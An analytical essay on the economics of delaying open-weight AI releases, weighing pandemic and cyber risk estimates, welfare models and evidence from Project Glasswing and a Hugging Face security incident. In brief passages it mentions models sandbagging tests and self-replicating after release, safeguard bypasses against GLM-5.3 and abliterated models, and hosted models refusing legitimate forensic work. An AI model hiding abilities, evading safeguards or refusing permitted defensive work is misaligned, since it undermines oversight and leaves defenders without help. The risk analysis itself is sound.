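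Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open-weight models with this ability would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". His numbers are not quite consistent, because a 0.1 per cent chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths, and reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33 per cent. An added chance of 0.1 per cent would be enough if the average pandemic killed 100 million people. Greenblatt may have assumed something like this, since he says rare and extremely deadly outbreaks account for much of the risk, but he does not show the calculation.

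He values each death at $1 million to $10 million, a range meant to include the wider economic damage of a pandemic. The figures below show how the cost changes with the assumptions.

| Added chance per year | Deaths in a pandemic | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 30 million | 3,000 | $3–30 billion |
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 | $30–300 billion |
| 0.33% | 30 million | 100,000 | $100 billion–$1 trillion |
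| 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 | $100 billion–$1 trillion |

Nagle and Yue's highest estimate of the replacement cost for all open-weight models in 2025 was $1.23 billion a year. At $1 million per death, an added chance of 0.004 per cent, or 1 in 24,000, would match that cost, and nobody can measure a probability that small. The replacement cost leaves out research, competition and people who can't use hosted models, but including them would have to raise it at least 80-fold to reach the bottom of Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt also calculates that, to justify the deaths on economic grounds, open weights would have to raise total economic output by about 0.1 to 1 per cent compared with releasing the same models in closed form, and he doubts that they would.

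The estimate depends heavily on how many people would attempt such an attack with at least slight competence. Greenblatt understands that his figure is similar to what experts in the field believe, but he names none of them. One reader objected that terrorists already have many cheap ways to cause mass damage and don't use them. This is good evidence that very few people want to kill as many others as possible. Greenblatt replied that even a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce probabilities as low as his, and that a widely publicised early attack could inspire imitators. Another reader thought 0.1 per cent was too low. If the first reader is right and the true figure is a tenth of Greenblatt's, the cost is still $10 billion to $100 billion a year.

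Another commenter found it suspicious that companies with closed models warn of mass death from open ones, and compared their warnings to past attempts to restrict encryption. The companies' commercial interest is a reason to want independent estimates, but it gives little reason to doubt Greenblatt's number, because he also argues that releasing the models may be the better choice.

### Why he thinks release may still be beneficial

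Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30 per cent, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average. He thinks open weights reduce this later danger because they let researchers outside the AI companies examine and retrain capable models, and because they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

Twenty per cent of a world population of about 8 billion is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open weights would therefore offset the 100,000 deaths it causes if it reduced later expected deaths by one part in 16,000. On this view the social cost of withholding the models is positive, even though withholding them would save 100,000 lives a year. Greenblatt does not make this calculation himself, and he says he has not fully justified his conclusion.

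But an equally small effect in the other direction would double the harm. Greenblatt accepts that open weights could also speed up general AI progress, which he thinks is probably bad. His readers suggested other ways release could add to the later danger. A state that can't train a leading model, such as North Korea, could adapt a public one. A model might hide its abilities during testing and then spread copies of itself once released. A pandemic might also leave governments less able to make good decisions about AI when they most need to.

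One commenter disputed the benefit, writing that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, delaying the largest models hinders safety research very little, and researchers can keep using small models until those become dangerous too. Greenblatt expected researchers to move to larger models but agreed that the benefit was uncertain. Counting which models appear in safety papers, as Trišović and colleagues did for other sciences, would help to settle this.

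Greenblatt would expect much less benefit from open weights if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. He thinks release would probably be harmful once models can make algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He declines to campaign for release even of less capable models, because the resulting deaths would be a serious harm and the benefit is uncertain.

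### How OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its rivals

Developers can't observe the added probability of a pandemic or a cyberattack, so they compare what different models can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it, so testing only the published version would understate the risk. OpenAI therefore trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, assuming that an attacker might have expertise and over a million dollars' worth of computing. It compared these versions with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with its own closed model o3.

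The retrained versions were less capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its threshold for high risk. In biology they were about level with the best existing open-weight models or slightly ahead. On a set of outside tests, they averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI concluded that a release might add a little to what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but not substantially more. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish.

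Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI did not retrain the rival models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's risk relative to theirs. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring if OpenAI misjudged o3. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35 per cent chance that o3, pushed to its limits, exceeded the kind of threshold that AI companies set for dangerous help with weapons.

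The timing of other releases also matters. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on the day in July 2025 when OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for the second time. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, K2 did about as well as the retrained gpt-oss. If the two were equally useful to an attacker who could run a model as large as K2, the three-week delay avoided almost none of this harm, since K2 was public before gpt-oss would have been. K2's release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss but didn't make anyone safer.

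None of these results yields a number for the formula. A gain of three to five points on a test could mean a negligible or a serious rise in the chance of an attack, and Wallace and colleagues offer no way to convert a test gain into a change in that chance.

### Assessments of open models in 2026

The later assessments mostly use the same method. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, but its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models' safeguards did.

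When Thinking Machines assessed its model Inkling, it compared test scores and also asked whether Inkling was so easy to adapt, or so good with images and sound, that it would make harmful abilities easier to use. The second check is sensible because a model that is no more capable than its rivals can still add risk if, for example, it runs on much cheaper hardware.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did advance what open-weight models could do. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it could build complete cyberattacks without human help, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple attempts to get past its safeguards worked 64 to 100 per cent of the time, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though it could also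 help defenders.

Anthropic sells a competing product, but an outside company's results support the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in 13 simulated multistage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to make similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 was therefore a clear advance over other open-weight models, but its main addition to what closed models offered was access to these abilities without a developer that could monitor or block their use.

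Some test scores probably exaggerate the advance. Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for weaknesses that researchers had planted in public software. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, the model used code it remembered from training. Remembering the original code does not help a model find a weakness that was already in that code. Z.ai's headline result may have a similar problem. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, ahead of leading American models, but CyberGym tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities that are already known.

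Z.ai announced its two-week delay partly to strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards, but Anthropic's tests suggest that the safeguards offered little protection afterwards. The delay may still have prevented two weeks of attacks using the model, plus any later attacks on weaknesses that Z.ai's security partners fixed in the meantime. As a hypothetical, if the model adds $500 million a year to the damage from cybercrime, a two-week delay avoids about $19 million of damage. No assessment described here estimates the real annual figure.

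### What irreversibility adds

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI found a similar fault in gpt-oss, it could publish a corrected version but could not recall the copies already downloaded.

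Environmental economists worked out how to value this difference. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered choices such as whether to build on a wilderness whose value is not yet known. Because building is irreversible, waiting has extra value if people will learn more while both options are still open. This is called the option value of waiting, or quasi-option value in the OECD's terms. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is something to learn.

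A small example shows how much the value of waiting depends on what the developer learns. Releasing a model now brings benefits of 100, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous and also causes a loss of 200. The expected value of releasing now is 100 − 20 = 80. Waiting one period reduces the benefits to 90.

If the test during the wait is perfect, the developer releases the model only if it is safe. The expected value is 0.9 × 90 = 81, so waiting is slightly better than releasing at once. If the test catches only half of dangerous models, there is a 5 per cent chance that the developer releases a dangerous one, whose benefits of 90 and losses of 200 leave a net loss of 110. The expected value falls to 81 − 0.05 × 110 = 75.5, and releasing at once is better. The figures below also include a case in which the developer learns nothing, and a more serious danger.

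| Decision | Expected value if the loss is 200 | Expected value if the loss is 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | 80 | 0 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 70 | −10 |
| Wait, and the test catches half of dangerous models | 75.5 | 35.5 |
| Wait, and the test is perfect | 81 | 81 |

Waiting without learning is worse than releasing now in both columns, even when the danger is severe. With a loss of 1,000, however, a mediocre test is enough to justify the wait. In general, waiting is better if

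share of dangerous models caught × chance of danger × (loss − remaining benefits) > benefits lost by waiting

With a loss of 200, the test must catch at least 91 per cent of dangerous models. False alarms raise this minimum by reducing the value of waiting. If the test catches every dangerous model but leads the developer to withhold 5 per cent of safe ones, that value falls from 81 to about 77.

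Models increasingly behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. A developer can make waiting more worthwhile by offering hosted access during the delay. If hosted access preserves 6 of the 10 in benefits that the wait would otherwise lose, and the developer can prevent misuse in the meantime, waiting with the test that catches half is worth 81.5 instead of 75.5, compared with 80 for releasing at once.

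The value of a delay also depends on whether waiting itself produces the information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the 1974 argument assumed that people would learn the same things whether or not they went ahead. This is only partly true of open weights. Defenders may find and fix weaknesses while a developer waits, but some dangers become apparent only when many people use and modify the model.

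What a developer learns from tests it runs during a delay is not a benefit of the delay if it could have run the same tests during training. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how fast to develop AI, doing safety research early is better than postponing it if the research is equally productive at any time and its results remain useful. Postponing it can be better only if stronger models make research more productive and early results would have become outdated, and even then the danger in the meantime may be too great.

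### Harm postponed and harm prevented

The expected-harm formula assumes that a delay prevents all the added harm that would have occurred during it. Sometimes the same harm happens later instead. Commey therefore counts the harm before and after release separately, and allows for attackers who get another model during the delay.

Suppose a model would cause $100 million of expected damage a year until companies replace some vulnerable software, which they will finish doing two years from now regardless of when the model is released. A six-month delay shortens the exposure from 24 months to 18 and prevents almost $50 million of damage. Now suppose that companies start replacing the software only when the model is released, and still need two years. The exposure lasts 24 months either way, so the delay only postpones the damage by six months, which is worth about $5 million at a discount rate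 of 5 per cent.

Discounting is less convincing when the harm is death. If a life counts equally whenever it is lost, a delay that postpones a pandemic by six months saves no lives, though the victims live half a year longer.

For biological weapons, the harm that a delay avoids may depend on how well companies that make DNA to order screen their orders and customers. Greenblatt thinks that much better screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but would not be enough against models that can help design new weapons. If governments were going to require such screening in two years, a six-month delay of all such models would avoid about a quarter of the deaths expected before then. If governments did nothing until the first attack, the delay would mostly postpone the deaths.

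## Whom the delay slows: attackers, defenders and the time to a substitute

A delay reduces harm only while attackers lack the capability, and it can increase harm if it keeps defenders waiting longer than attackers. If a criminal group finds a substitute after one month and a hospital's security staff find one after twelve, the hospital spends eleven months facing better-equipped attackers. Commey's welfare model shows when such a gap makes withholding a mistake. Its inputs are illustrative, so it can't quantify the effect of any real delay, but it helps identify what one would have to measure.

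### Four policies and three groups

Commey imagines a developer that already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence. The developer can choose among four policies.

| Policy | Who gets the model |
| --- | --- |
| Controlled access | Only customers or approved users of a hosted version; the weights stay private |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders now, and everyone after a fixed time |
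| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone now, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone now, with almost no safeguards |

Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute if the developer withholds the weights. They can steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival's release. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving cyber defenders earlier access, accepts that restrictions can't fully stop such attackers. Opportunistic attackers would misuse a model if it were free and easy to get, but don't look for one. Dispersed defenders are the many software maintainers and security teams who each know their own systems.

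Commey models sophisticated attackers and defenders as each finding a substitute at a random time, with a constant yearly rate λ for each group. A group's average wait is then 1/λ years, and its chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The baseline rates are 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43.

Welfare is the discounted sum of all future benefits minus harms, less a one-time loss from anything irreversible:

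W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here r is the discount rate and b(t) is the yearly flow of ordinary benefits at time t, such as privacy, competition and local control. I is the expected loss from the fact that nobody can recall published weights. H(t) is the yearly flow of harm, which has two parts:

H = h(attackers' capability − defenders' capability) + opportunistic misuse

Each group's capability rises when it gets the model or a substitute. The defenders' capability also rises as more people take part, because different maintainers look after different software. The function h grows faster as the attackers' lead widens, so a large lead does disproportionate damage.

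The welfare of immediate release minus the welfare of controlled access is the social cost of withholding the weights for good.

### Who gets a substitute first

A group that finds a substitute after T years and keeps it forever has e^(−rT)/r discounted years of access. Averaging this over all possible values of T gives

discounted access = λ / [r(λ + r)]

At Commey's discount rate of 35 per cent, sophisticated attackers have 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30) = 2.09 discounted years of access under restriction and defenders have 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05) = 1.90, a difference of about 0.18. Discounted access rises with λ, so the group that finds a substitute faster always has more of it on average, although with these rates defenders still find a substitute first 42 per cent of the time.

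If both groups could use published weights immediately, each would have 1/0.35 = 2.86 discounted years. Immediate release would then add 0.95 discounted years for defenders and 0.77 for sophisticated attackers.

This apparent argument for release leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have no other way to get the model. The figures below show how likely each group is to have a substitute one year after the developer decides to withhold the model.

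| Group | Has a substitute after a year | Would have the model only because of a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispersed defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | About 100% |

The result also measures only time, and a year of access may let an attacker do more damage than it lets a defender prevent. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (at rates of 2 and 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders. After a year, release still adds more to the attackers' expected capability (0.68) than to the defenders' (0.61).

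Attackers may not find substitutes faster than defenders, who can openly buy access to most closed models. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, release after a year's delay would add 3.7 times as much expected capability to attackers as to defenders.

### How fast attackers must be before release wins

Commey next asks how quickly sophisticated attackers must find substitutes for release to be better than controlled access. The answer is simple if harm rises in proportion to the attackers' lead. Let G be the total discounted harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the first day. Let L be the net loss from release if these attackers could never find a substitute. When they find substitutes at rate s, a share s/(s + r) of G happens even under controlled access. Release is therefore better when

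G × s/(s + r) > L

If L is between zero and G, this gives a threshold for the attackers' rate:

s* = r × (L/G) / (1 − L/G)

As an invented example, suppose sophisticated attackers would do $100 million of harm with the model. Release would also cause $30 million of opportunistic misuse and a $20 million irreversible loss, but it would provide $50 million in ordinary benefits and $40 million in better defence. L is then 100 + 30 + 20 − 50 − 40 = $60 million, and the threshold is 0.53 a year. Release is better than delay if the attackers' average wait for a substitute is less than 1.9 years. More opportunistic misuse would shorten that limit.

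| Opportunistic misuse | L | Release wins if attackers' average wait is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $30 million | $60 million | Under 1.9 years |
| $50 million | $80 million | Under 8.6 months |
| $70 million or more | $100 million or more | Never short enough |

The bottom row has no threshold because, even if sophisticated attackers already have a substitute, the harm from opportunistic attackers and irreversible losses outweighs the benefits and better defence that release brings. There is also no threshold if the benefits are so large that L is negative, because release is then better however slow the attackers are.

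People who favour release often point out that hostile states already have comparable models. In the example, that would remove the whole $100 million from the case for withholding. Whether to publish would then depend on the other four amounts, and the argument about hostile states provides no information about those.

### When a head start protects anyone

A defender-first window works only if the selected defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate m, attackers find substitutes at a rate s and the window lasts t years, the chance of success is

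probability = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The first factor is the chance that the defender finishes before the attacker. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. Commey's baseline uses m = 2.5 (an average deployment time of about five months) and s = 0.95. In the less favourable case below, defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months.

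| Length of window | m = 2.5, s = 0.95 | m = 0.5, s = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| Six months | 60% | 10% |
| One year | 70% | 11% |
| No end | 72% | 11% |

Extending the window from six months to a year achieves almost nothing in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, a two-week window like the one Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3 is too short for most defenders to finish.

These chances are for one representative defender, and Commey leaves out leaks from the selected group, which do happen. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users in a private online forum got into Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders, that same month.

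A developer may also delay release for the wrong length of time. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a related game-theoretic study, a laboratory weighs what it loses by waiting against defenders' welfare, so it may choose too short a window. Commey also describes the opposite incentive, where a company that earns money from hosted access may restrict a model for longer than is good for society.

### Evidence from Project Glasswing

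The best evidence on a real defender-first window comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). The paper compares 13 large American organisations that had access to Mythos Preview through Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from access, from October 2025 to September 2026. Relative to the Chinese firms, the organisations with access increased their disclosures of software vulnerabilities by about 120 per cent, or 36 per firm each month. However, Mythos Preview is a closed model, and Anthropic had not promised to publish its weights.

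The Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules, so Mosk also used 26 large firms from other countries as a comparison. Disclosures rose by about 40 per cent relative to these firms, though this estimate is less certain. The comparison ends in May 2026 because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing when it expanded in June, so it misses much of the increase, which came later.

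Mosk found no sign that software makers took longer to fix the flaws outsiders reported. But attacks did not clearly fall. After Glasswing began, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws these firms published in an average month within three months, the same number as before. The share of published flaws that attackers exploited did fall, because the firms published many more flaws that attackers weren't using. Some of those flaws might have led to attacks later, and attackers had probably developed many of the exploits they used in this period before Glasswing began. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate change in either direction. They don't yet show how much harm, if any, the window prevented.

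Some benefits reached firms outside the programme. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, did not have Mythos Preview. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese firms. However, part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

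Volunteers who maintain open-source software had more trouble keeping up with reported flaws than large firms did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all kinds in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629, or 12 per cent.

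These counts allow a rough guess at m. If maintainers had known about the average flaw for three months, a 12 per cent success rate implies that m is about 0.5 a year. With attackers at Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, a one-year window would then protect a project only 26 per cent of the time, rather than 70. The true value of m could be higher, because Anthropic doesn't learn of every fix and many reports may have been recent. It could also be lower, because a fix protects users only after they install it.

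The attackers' rate is no easier to estimate. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete cyberattacks, came out about three months later. One release is not enough to calculate a rate, and it doesn't show how many attackers had already found another route.

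### What the simulation depends on

Commey compared all four policies by choosing a baseline value for every input and calculating welfare in arbitrary units. The defender-first window scored highest at −1.07, followed by safeguarded open weights at −1.11, controlled access at −1.46 and minimally restricted weights at −1.96. In this baseline, permanently withholding the weights instead of publishing them with safeguards has a social cost of 0.35. Delaying the safeguarded release for the length of the best window has a social cost of about −0.04, so the delay is slightly beneficial. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

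The baseline assumes that default safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, which is probably too optimistic. CBS News reported that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which refers to removing a model's tendency to refuse requests. An opportunistic attacker doesn't need the skill to remove the safeguards if someone else has already published a version without them.

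If the safeguards deter nobody, Commey's formulas give −2.21 for safeguarded release and about −1.61 for the best window. Controlled access stays at −1.46 and becomes the best policy. With the other inputs unchanged, it is the best policy whenever safeguards deter less than about 18 per cent of opportunistic misuse.

Commey also varied thirteen inputs together, testing 2,048 combinations and recording which policy had the highest welfare in each.

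| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges that Commey chose and are not probabilities. When he repeats the exercise with narrower ranges, controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations. With wider ranges, it is best in 32.3 per cent, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent. Someone could therefore support either policy by choosing the ranges.

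Within the ranges considered, opportunistic misuse and the ordinary benefits of release affect the choice more than the speed of sophisticated attackers, which gets most of the attention in arguments about withholding. Controlled access is best in 25.3 per cent of combinations of inputs when attackers are in the slowest quarter of their range relative to defenders, and in 12.9 per cent when they are in the fastest. The share rises from 2.5 to 38.2 per cent as opportunistic misuse goes from its lowest quarter to its highest, and falls from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the ordinary benefits of release increase.

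The baseline also assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately. When Commey added set-up times of up to nine months, immediate safeguarded release did better than the window only if defenders started using the weights sooner than sophisticated attackers did. A small hospital without suitable chips may take longer to do so than a criminal group that has them.

Commey lists six quantities that the theory needs and nobody has measured:

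1. How long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long different defenders take to get one that they can lawfully use, and what it costs them.
3. How long defenders take to turn access into tested and deployed protection.
4. How many attackers act only because of an easy public release, and how much harm they do.
5. How much extra protection comes from wider participation, and whether it is cheaper to turn a model's abilities into attacks or into protection.
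6. How often hosted models block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether sensitive material can stay in-house.

The measured lags between open and closed models don't provide the first quantity. Mosk's results are relevant to the third, but mostly for large firms. The main evidence for the sixth is a single incident.

### What the Hugging Face incident adds

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's staff then had to reconstruct the agents' actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. The hosted models they tried first treated the reconstruction as an attack and "refused a large part of that work", according to Hugging Face's later report, quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

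Hugging Face's staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, so they did not have to send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) says that using AI reduced days of work to hours. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun the reconstruction with open models before the two companies' teams made contact.

This is good evidence that relying on hosted models can harm defenders. Each hour lost in an investigation can give an attacker more time to use stolen passwords. This harm is part of the gross benefit loss when a delay leaves defenders without a model they can run themselves.

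The incident doesn't show how large that cost is. Nobody ran the same analysis with an unrestricted hosted model or an older open one, so it is unknown how much GLM-5.2 in particular contributed. One company's experience can't establish how often hosted models refuse such work. The incident also doesn't show that publishing more weights would have prevented the attack, which came from OpenAI's internal tests with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends that defenders test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

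Other measures could let a developer delay a public release without leaving every defender unable to investigate an attack. By May 2026 Anthropic had begun letting approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. Commey suggests emergency access for identified responders, or a private copy of an unpublished model.

But hosted access can disappear. In June 2026 the Trump administration moved to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Commey's baseline sets the cost of such failures at zero. When he raises it across his tested range, the share of combinations in which controlled access is best falls from 25.8 to 12.7 per cent.

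Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so a delay of little more than a month would have made it unavailable for the investigation. DeepSeek had released V4, another open-weight model with similar results on cyber tests, in April. If V4 could have done the work almost as well, delaying GLM-5.2 would have slowed Hugging Face very little, but having no capable open-weight model at all could have delayed it by days.

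Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 5 per cent chance a year of a similar attack, and hosted models refuse to help in half of the cases. If each refusal sets an organisation back two days, and each lost day costs $100,000, the organisations lose $5 million a year when they have no open-weight model. If an older open-weight model reduces the lost time to half a day, they lose $1.25 million a year while they wait for a newer one that would remove the loss entirely. A three-month delay of the newer model then costs them about $310,000. These numbers are invented, but researchers could gather real ones by giving several response teams the same attack records and different models, then comparing how long each team takes and what it misses.

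## A worked estimate of one six-month delay

Postponing a popular open-weight model by six months in 2025 would have cost its users about $9 million to $92 million in higher bills, if a substitute had arrived after three months. Weaker competition would have added a few million dollars. Losses to research and to people who can't use hosted models might have made the total ten times as large, but nobody has measured them. On the published harm estimate, a chance of more than 1.23 per cent that the model could help amateurs cause a pandemic would have outweighed the higher bills.

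The model is hypothetical and several of the inputs are guesses. The calculation mainly helps to find out which inputs matter.

### The case and its inputs

Suppose a developer could publish a language model's weights on 1 January 2025 but postpones the release to 1 July and offers no hosted access in the meantime. On 1 April, a rival publishes an open-weight model that serves the same users and attackers equally well. The effective delay is then three months for both groups.

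| Input | Value | Unit | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announced delay | 6 | Months | Assumption |
| Time to a substitute | 3 | Months | Assumption |
| Attribution share | 10–30 | Per cent | Assumption, guided by *State of AI* |
| Replacement cost, all open-weight models | 0.35–1.23 | $ billion a year | Nagle and Yue |
| Unrealised savings | 24.8 | $ billion a year | Nagle and Yue |
| Welfare gain from a 1 per cent price cut on a quarter of the market | 9–48 | $ million a year | Calculated from assumed margins and elasticities |
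| Spillover multiplier | 1, 5 or 10 | Ratio | Assumption |
| Expected harm if the model is dangerous | 100–1,000 | $ billion a year | One person's judgement, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* |

All the dollar figures except the last describe the 2025 market.

The attribution share applies to a successful model. *State of AI* reports that by late 2025 no open-weight model consistently had more than about 20 to 25 per cent of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. Most models had much less. From November 2024 to November 2025, Moonshot's models together handled under 3 per cent of the tokens of the ten largest open-weight developers, partly because Kimi K2 came out only in July.

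The range may also be too low. At the end of 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-weight use. In June 2026, DeepSeek processed 3 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, about half the total for the four Chinese developers that Asplund lists.

A developer's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of spending. Anthropic has only about 12 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026). In one week of September 2025, DeepSeek's models earned $76,000 of the $142,000 that Nagle and Yue recorded for leading developers of open-weight models. This calculation should use the model's share of the extra cost users would pay for substitutes, but nobody has published that figure.

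### Higher bills for users

The direct loss is what users pay for worse or dearer substitutes while they wait:

direct loss = replacement cost × effective delay in years × attribution share

low: $0.35 billion × 0.25 × 10% = $8.75 million

high: $1.23 billion × 0.25 × 30% = $92.25 million

Even the low figure may be too high for customers of hosting companies, because many of them could have kept using an older open-weight model. Some would also have been slow to adopt the new one. Demirer and colleagues found that most companies that used several models through Microsoft's cloud service in June 2025 relied on one model for over 90 per cent of their use. If the new model's share had grown steadily from zero to 20 per cent during the three months, its average share would have been 10 per cent.

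The direct loss also depends on the size of the market. Using the later estimate of $12.5 billion for 2025 instead of $35.1 billion lowers the loss to between $3 million and $33 million. Gartner (2025) forecast worldwide spending on generative AI models of $14.2 billion, which also suggests a smaller market.

A larger open-weight share would push the loss back up. The replacement cost is based on an average share of about 20 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, but Demirer and colleagues describe a peak of 45 per cent in August 2025. If the average had been 45 per cent, the replacement cost would be about three times as high under the formula given earlier.

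The market had grown so much by 2026 that these totals are a poor guide to a delay today. Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of $44 billion by mid-May, according to S&P Global (2026), although this includes more than API access. If customers spend $50 billion a year on model access and open-weight models handle half of the tokens, the same formula gives a replacement cost of $1.8 billion to $6.25 billion and a direct loss of $45 million to $469 million, about five times the 2025 result.

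### How the same delay comes to cost $12.4 billion

The most tempting mistake is to multiply the unrealised savings by the announced delay:

$24.8 billion × 0.5 = $12.4 billion

This figure is 134 times the high estimate of the direct loss and about 1,400 times the low one. Three differences account for the gap with the high estimate. This figure counts unrealised savings, which are 20 times the replacement cost. It uses the announced delay, which is twice the effective delay. It also credits the model with the full amount instead of 30 per cent, which multiplies the result by another 3.3.

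The first of these steps weakens the estimate most, because customers could have had those savings from models that were already public, even if the new one was delayed.

Much of the $24.8 billion is also a transfer from customers to sellers, which cancels out in total welfare. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* treats licence fees between companies the same way in its welfare calculation.

### Competition and access

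In the earlier example of a 1 per cent price cut by closed developers, losing three months of the welfare gain costs $2 million to $12 million. This line needs no attribution share because the example already describes the effect of one release.

Less competition could also encourage investment, which would offset some of the loss. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a study of companies that control access to AI models and compete with their customers, assumes that effects on innovation cancel 10 to 20 per cent of the gain from fairer access. The same assumption would reduce the competition line in this estimate by at most $2.4 million. The offset would be much larger if lower prices stopped a developer from building its next model.

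For access, the calculation uses a spillover multiplier, which is the total loss divided by the direct loss. The total loss is the direct loss plus the losses to research, local users and later innovation. A multiplier of 1 means there are no losses beyond the direct loss.

| Spillover multiplier | Direct loss | Competition | Access | Gross benefit loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $9–92 million | $2–12 million | $0 | $11–104 million |
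| 5 | $9–92 million | $2–12 million | $35–369 million | $46–473 million |
| 10 | $9–92 million | $2–12 million | $79–830 million | $90–935 million |

No study establishes the size of the multiplier. Nagle and Yue think the spillovers could be larger than the value they measured. If so, the multiplier is above 2 when that value is taken to be the replacement cost, and above 21 when it is taken to be the $24.8 billion.

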